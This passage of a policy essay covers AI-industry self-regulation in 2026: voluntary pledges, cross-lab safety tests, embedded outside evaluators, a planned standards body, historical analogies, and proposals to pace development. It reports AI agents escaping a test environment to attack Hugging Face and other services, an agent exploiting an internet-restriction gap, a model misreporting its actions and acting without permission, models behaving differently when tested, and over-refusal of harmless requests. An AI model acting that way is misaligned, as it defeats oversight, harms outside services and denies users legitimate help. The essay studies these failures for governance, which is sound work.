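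Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a similar complaint about the Paris Call. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, he did not object to the statement's content but predicted that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before." Canada's government had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a company that also signed, so the government has a financial interest in not being too strict. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion column about the 2025 summit, compares the situation to car safety, where thousands of people died before seat belts became mandatory in the 1960s.

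Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows which laws would have passed if companies had promised nothing. Still, the pledges did not deter California's legislators, who borrowed from them, while Congress had both the 2023 commitments and years of warnings and did not act. This suggests that pledges influence the content of laws more than whether they pass. Anthropic had published its framework eight months before Seoul, so even the Seoul pledge spread a practice that already existed.

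If this is right, vague wording does more damage than it first appears to. A legislature that copied the Accord as it stands would require every company to hire an auditor but let the company decide what the auditor checks.

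## Checking compliance: outside evaluators and an industry standards body

A company that holds a model back needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, but under pledges and safety frameworks it mostly has to take their word for it.

Better inspection can also have the same effect as a much larger penalty, because a company is penalized only if someone discovers the breach. In the worked example of two companies with nearly finished models, a penalty below 2 changed nothing, and one above 4 made waiting the best choice whatever the rival did. Suppose the penalty for skipping tests is 10. If outsiders discover one breach in ten, the average penalty is 1 and both companies still rush. If they discover three in ten, the average is 3, and each company waits if it trusts the other to wait. If they discover half, the average is 5, and each company waits whatever the other does.

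### Testing a rival's models

Competitors have the skill to test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI agent did much of the testing by inventing situations, playing the user and trying to draw out bad behaviour. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model gave the scores, in nearly all cases without being told which model it was judging.

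No model was severely misaligned, and o3 often did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When the system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks, often after a direct request. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The summary of the findings ranks o4-mini alongside o3, but the detailed results put it with the weaker models on misuse.

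OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models in return, including on how well they resisted jailbreaks and how often they invented facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than conversational models such as GPT-4.1, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025).

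The exercise worked well for finding faults that a model's own developer had missed, but it was a poor way to check whether a rival was keeping a promise, because every model tested was already on sale. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on a model's private reasoning, and it avoided precise comparisons because it knew its own models much better. Both companies also relaxed some of their filters for the tests, so the results describe the models rather than the products customers used. Each company also needed the other's consent. Wired reported that same August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms, though Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests.

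OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have published a second round. Developers also test competitors' models on their own, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. But a company that tests a rival alone chooses what to publish and gains if the rival looks dangerous.

### What visiting evaluators could and could not see

An outside organisation has less to gain from the result than the developer does. METR, a non-profit, has examined models for most of the leading American developers. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw an unredacted draft of the report, but for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

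Companies also controlled what such evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model's raw reasoning and tried a version without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication.

The most demanding test of this system came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had noticed gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse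 than a person's.

OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood edited its structure and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that, while drafting and redacting the report, they had worried that harsh treatment might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. Evaluators who depend on invitations therefore have a reason to soften their criticism.

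### The commitments of September 2026

An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a developer's systems and processes, much as an employee does. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a team of these evaluators without waiting for other companies. The team would verify that Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any agreement on the pace of development. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

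On 22 September, OpenAI gave some details of the outside assessments it wanted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors would examine the company's safety cases, checking whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also attack OpenAI's safeguards. The company would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

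Publication became the main dispute. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Yet two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

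More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators, at a minimum, control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

### What had begun by December

Anthropic moved first and went further, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

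METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is still working out the terms for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

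On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are clearest. It is based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press accounts.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
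|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From October; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; evaluators must involve OpenAI before a serious talk with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
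| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything outside the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

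METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two organisations agreeing on what it would cover.

Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats adding to a developer's capacity to assess its models in this way as one legitimate use of outside assessors. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives a rival little evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

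OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

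Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but made the more basic objection that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list and the one that matters most to a competitor deciding whether to hold back. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The programme may satisfy the Accord's looser wording.

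It is reasonable for OpenAI to want to confirm casual remarks before an evaluator repeats them, because the evaluator may get the facts wrong. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which warns readers. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to justify, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but rivals and the public will not.

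Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Still, preparing for an inspection can itself reveal problems. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering records for METR.

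Neither company's programme was known to have produced a full public report by early December. METR could eventually judge Anthropic and OpenAI by the same standard, which no evaluator at a single company can do. That would require broader access at OpenAI, and it would be difficult if the companies barred evaluators from working at both. Anthropic already keeps the embedded team's work from METR colleagues on other projects. But a rival needs only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a company really stopped training when it said it had, rather than details of how a model works. METR could publish that answer without revealing a trade secret.

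### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluators

Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) concluded that an investigation on these terms is not truly independent.

Some evaluators depend less on AI companies for money than others. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR also takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion column in The American Conservative, objects that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president,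 Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

These ties do not give Anthropic control over METR, and a donor's family connection is weaker than a contract. But they matter more while METR is the only evaluator with full access. Adding a second team with different funders would address the objection better than any disclosure.

The same column puts Anthropic's contract with Accenture at $1 billion over five years. If that is right, it would be a small part of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, but a very large sum for Faculty. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients use Claude. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It is hard to see how Faculty could meet the second condition on those terms.

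The bigger weakness is that these arrangements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to renew the agreement or refuse the next request for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The examiners work for the regulator, and a bank cannot choose them, dismiss them or redact their findings before the regulator sees them. The regulator can also order the bank to change, whereas METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Even with these powers, bank supervisors can fail. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March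 2023, and faulted the supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

### What bills in Congress would require

A law could take some of these choices away from the companies. In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation with requirements for testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law would stop a company from ending the arrangement at will, but it would still have to specify who picks the evaluators and what happens when they report a breach.

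Members of Congress have proposed both stricter and milder schemes. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a model until they had complied, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also arrange outside assessments, so the government rather than the developer would choose who examined a model.

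The VET AI Act, first introduced by Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for auditing AI systems, and an advisory committee would recommend qualifications for auditors. Developers could still refuse an audit, but the guidelines and qualifications would help customers and governments tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

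As far as is known, Congress has not passed either proposal. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan for an AI standards body that would not need Congress. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American body in July 2026, either as a partnership with the government or as an industry self-regulator, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei's September essay.

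Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The Chinese journalist 李 gives this account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarising what people familiar with the plan told The Information.

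The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its proposed tasks are to:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards that someone can test;
- certify independent auditors.

The third task would address the worst fault of the joint pledges, their vague wording. The fourth could reduce a developer's power over its evaluators, because the developer would have to choose them from a list it did not write alone. But the same developers would set up and presumably pay for the body that compiled the list.

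The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing for the government, but some members doubted it had enough resources to test the most advanced models. The group also had not settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be subject to the first evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry worry that such rules would make it harder for smaller competitors to take part.

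Possible leaders included former Trump AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, former Biden science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. She would be well qualified, but she would be advising a body that certified her own organisation and its competitors. The group had not yet approached everyone on its lists.

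Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers for the authority. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of early December, none of the three companies was known to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

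### FINRA and the power to exclude

The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break them. It can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from the industry for life.

FINRA's power comes from the law. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong, so an expelled firm loses its business. FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. This oversight gives brokers some protection against unfair treatment by competitors, and the public some protection against a regulator that is too friendly to its members. But the protection isn't guaranteed, as FINRA failed to catch the huge fraud run by Bernard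 Madoff, who had once sat on the board of its predecessor.

The planned authority would have neither of these supports, so if it expelled OpenAI, the company could keep selling the same models to the same customers.

### Responsible Care, a programme without inspectors

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without such powers. In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme named Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport, but they assessed their own progress. The association had no outside inspectors and did not publish individual companies' results. It could expel companies that ignored the codes but had not done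 so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether companies in the programme improved their environmental performance faster than those outside it. They used official data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 American chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

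Members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could hide behind the programme's good reputation when nobody checked or punished them. Companies did not join at random, so the study cannot prove that membership itself slowed improvement. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later did more to address this problem and found a similar result. Using data from about 3,300 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

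By contrast, the same two researchers estimated that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by more than two thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, which gave managers a reason to use good safety advice, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. For AI developers, this suggests that shared standards alone might work quite well against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights. They would do much less to prevent harm to outsiders, where inspection and penalties matter more.

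### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear companies built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Within nine months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years, watching people work as well as reading documents. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

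The other companies' chief executives see the grades, but the public does not. The head of a badly run plant has to face those executives at a yearly meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, backs up this system with its own inspectors at every plant and the power to shut a reactor down.

The record improved greatly. James Ellis, who then led the institute, told a presidential commission in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. This evidence is weaker than that from the chemical studies because every operator joined, which left no comparison group. Government rules also became stricter after the accident, and operators had a financial reason to keep their reactors running.

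The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, as Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In March 1987 the government ordered the plant to shut down after operators were caught sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Pressure from other companies worked only after the government had closed the plant. But both the institute and the government failed to notice in time that acid was eating through the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten almost all the way through.

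### What separated success from failure

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies in the trade association | Every operator of a commercial reactor | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public, by law | Undecided |
| Inspectors | None; companies assessed themselves | The institute and staff from other operators | FINRA's own examiners | Certified auditors, and perhaps the authority itself |
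| Penalty | Expulsion, never used in the period that King and Lenox studied | Higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives | Fines, suspension or a ban | None announced |
| Government's role | None in the programme | A separate agency can close a plant | A separate agency approves rules and reviews penalties | No oversight in the current plan |

Both of the stronger systems used inspectors whom the inspected company did not choose, and both imposed serious consequences for a bad result. The chemical programme did neither in its first decade. The chemical industry later required members to hire outside auditors, which suggests that it had come to see self-assessment as a weakness.

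Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and one serious accident could turn the public against them all, so each has a selfish interest in the others' safety. But in the 1980s most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions and did not compete for customers, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without losing anything. OpenAI would be at a serious disadvantage if Google's engineers inspected its training methods, so an AI standards body would need inspectors from outside the industry.

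Keeping grades secret would also be harder to defend for AI. Nuclear operators could do it because a public agency had its own inspectors on site. The United States has no such agency for AI, so if grades were secret, everyone outside the authority would again have to rely on the companies' word.

The authority could still acquire some power without a new law. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that failed an inspection, and government departments or large businesses could refuse to buy from it. The three founders could also sign a contract requiring any of them that broke the rules to pay a large sum. For any of these penalties to work, the authority would first need standards precise enough for an inspector to decide whether a developer had failed.

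## Proposals to slow development together

Developers must agree on what to slow before outside inspectors can confirm that they have slowed down. A company that delays a release can still use the model internally, where it may cause accidents or help build its successor. Pausing training stops a model from becoming more capable, but the company can keep selling the models it already has. A pacing agreement would let developers keep training and releasing models but limit how fast they increase capabilities.

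These differences matter for safety. For example, delaying releases would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during tests that the companies ran before or apart from any release.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

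Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used it well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is less convincing as an objection to the letter's other aim of giving developers and governments time to agree on safety rules.

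### The employees' statement of July 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The number later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

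Competition gave employees a good reason to turn to the government. One supporter, who missed the chance to sign the letter, worried in *We Should Slow Down* (2026) that the two leading companies were under pressure from competition and from debts they had to repay. Management supported the letter too. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

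### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had already begun to slow some of its work after its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face and several other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to tighten security, attack its own research systems to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

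OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company set no date for starting it. Smaller runs went ahead, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. By early September, OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The pause was therefore narrow, though it affected an expensive part of the company's research.

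It is unclear whether the pause made any rival slow down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar pause, lasting several weeks, in the use of higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed this about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but it was responding to incidents involving its own models. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for both pauses. No comparable pause at Google or Meta is publicly known, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as doing the opposite.

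In September OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. The following week the company cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further rather than abandon it.

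Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back new models at the Opus and Mythos levels until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up first. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google had launched several Gemini 4 models by then, so the exception may have applied.

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards.

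### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei's essay turned this general support for pacing into a plan. His case for acting now was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

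His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are his own judgement, and the essay does not derive them. But his point does not depend on the exact date, because agents that ignore their limits become more dangerous as they become more capable, even if they behave no worse.

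Under the plan, each company would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. The steps could overlap, and Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support because of antitrust law.

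Amodei wanted to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, but he did not propose to stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four uses for that time: running AI companies with fewer mistakes, aligning models with human values, learning what happens inside them, and testing them more thoroughly. He also thought the public needed time to debate how society should use the technology.

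### How others replied

Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. At a staff meeting shortly before the essay appeared, he had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui. Outlook India reports that Musk replied only "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

Reports conflict on whether Google DeepMind supported a slowdown. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, includes Demis Hassabis among the supporters, but Outlook India reports that the company did not endorse one. Hassabis may have supported the general idea without committing the company to it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers compete to buy, showed his position most clearly by opposing the federal standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted.

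President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The exchange was partly a joke, but the president's refusal was a serious obstacle because the second and third steps depend on the US government.

### What an agreement could limit

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, developers could agree to limit or control the amount of computation used in training, the kinds of training run, the use of AI to improve AI, and progress past set levels of capability.

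Computation is the easiest to measure. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually used, and the length of the run. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Outsiders can roughly check a company's figures against its purchases of chips and electricity.

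A company could evade a cap by dividing one long run into several that it reports separately. It could also use computation more efficiently. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After two years, a company under a fixed cap could train a model that would have needed four times as much computation when the cap began. This is a serious problem because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration, as a METR employee notes in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A temporary cap might also lead to a sudden jump when it ended, if companies kept buying chips in the meantime.

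An agreement could instead forbid particular kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, or any run in which a model can reach the internet. Only someone inside the company could check this properly, by comparing its list of training tasks with its computers' activity logs. Forbidden training would also be hard to distinguish from permitted training. A model that practises repairing software learns much of what it needs to attack software, and a company could describe a forbidden run as research on a model it never intended to sell. OpenAI's two-week pause, for example, covered only models intended for deployment.

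Banning the use of AI to improve AI would be hard because companies already depend on it. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. Amodei prefers a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors. An evaluator could check compliance from records of who used the model and for what.

A simple example shows why a wait might work. Suppose an AI company takes 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The first five models take 232.5 days in total. If the pattern continued, all later models would arrive within another 7.5 days. The table adds a wait after each of the first four models and assumes that work on the next model stops during each wait.

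| Wait after each new model | Time to build five models | Shortest possible gap between later models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 232.5 days | Close to zero |
| 14 days | 288.5 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 472.5 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 592.5 days | 90 days |

The actual delays would be shorter than these because the company would keep working with its older models during the wait. It could also release many small updates, each too minor to count as a new model, or describe capabilities work as safety research if the rule exempted such research.

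The remaining option is a capability checkpoint. If a model could break into well-defended systems at a certain rate, for example, its developer would have to provide specified evidence of safety before training it further. This comes closest to limiting the danger itself, but it depends on honest and thorough tests. A company could test a model half-heartedly, or train it to do well on the safety checks without making it safer in general. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

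OpenAI hopes that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, will make checkpoints comparable between companies. Mowshowitz welcomed the published figures but noted that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from teaching models to reason and from other training after the first stage, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Scores also vary with the text used and with how a model divides words into units. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

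No single limit is both easy to verify and closely tied to danger. A waiting period and a checkpoint would complement each other fairly well, because an evaluator can confirm that the developer waited, and the developer can use the time to produce the evidence the checkpoint requires.

### The November sequel

Amodei took a similar approach in a second essay, published on 30 November, which set out five principles for a federal law. He also described what Anthropic had begun to do without such a law. The table draws on Amodei, Diario TI, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed account.

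| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before each frontier training run, with independent audits | Assesses risks before more powerful runs; its Responsible Scaling Officer signs them off |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by public agencies or licensed organisations that could block training or deployment | Lets outside organisations examine its models, but they cannot block them |
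| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside every frontier developer | Has hosted a METR team since October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor; an agency could extend it | Waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work |
| Pacing the frontier | Evidence of better safety before developers pass certain levels of capability | Has moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and paused general release of new frontier models |

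Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks. Anthropic said no safety incident had caused it, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. Meanwhile, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

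A compulsory wait would put a leading company at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one, because its closest rivals would have to wait too. But if the rule covered only models that advanced the frontier, a company slightly behind could keep using its newest model while the leader waited, and so catch up. Amodei also wants the law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

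Altman and Brockman published their own proposal within hours. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI can surpass people, and developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Diario TI, the main difference is that OpenAI relies on standards agreed among developers, while Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

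### Objections and replies

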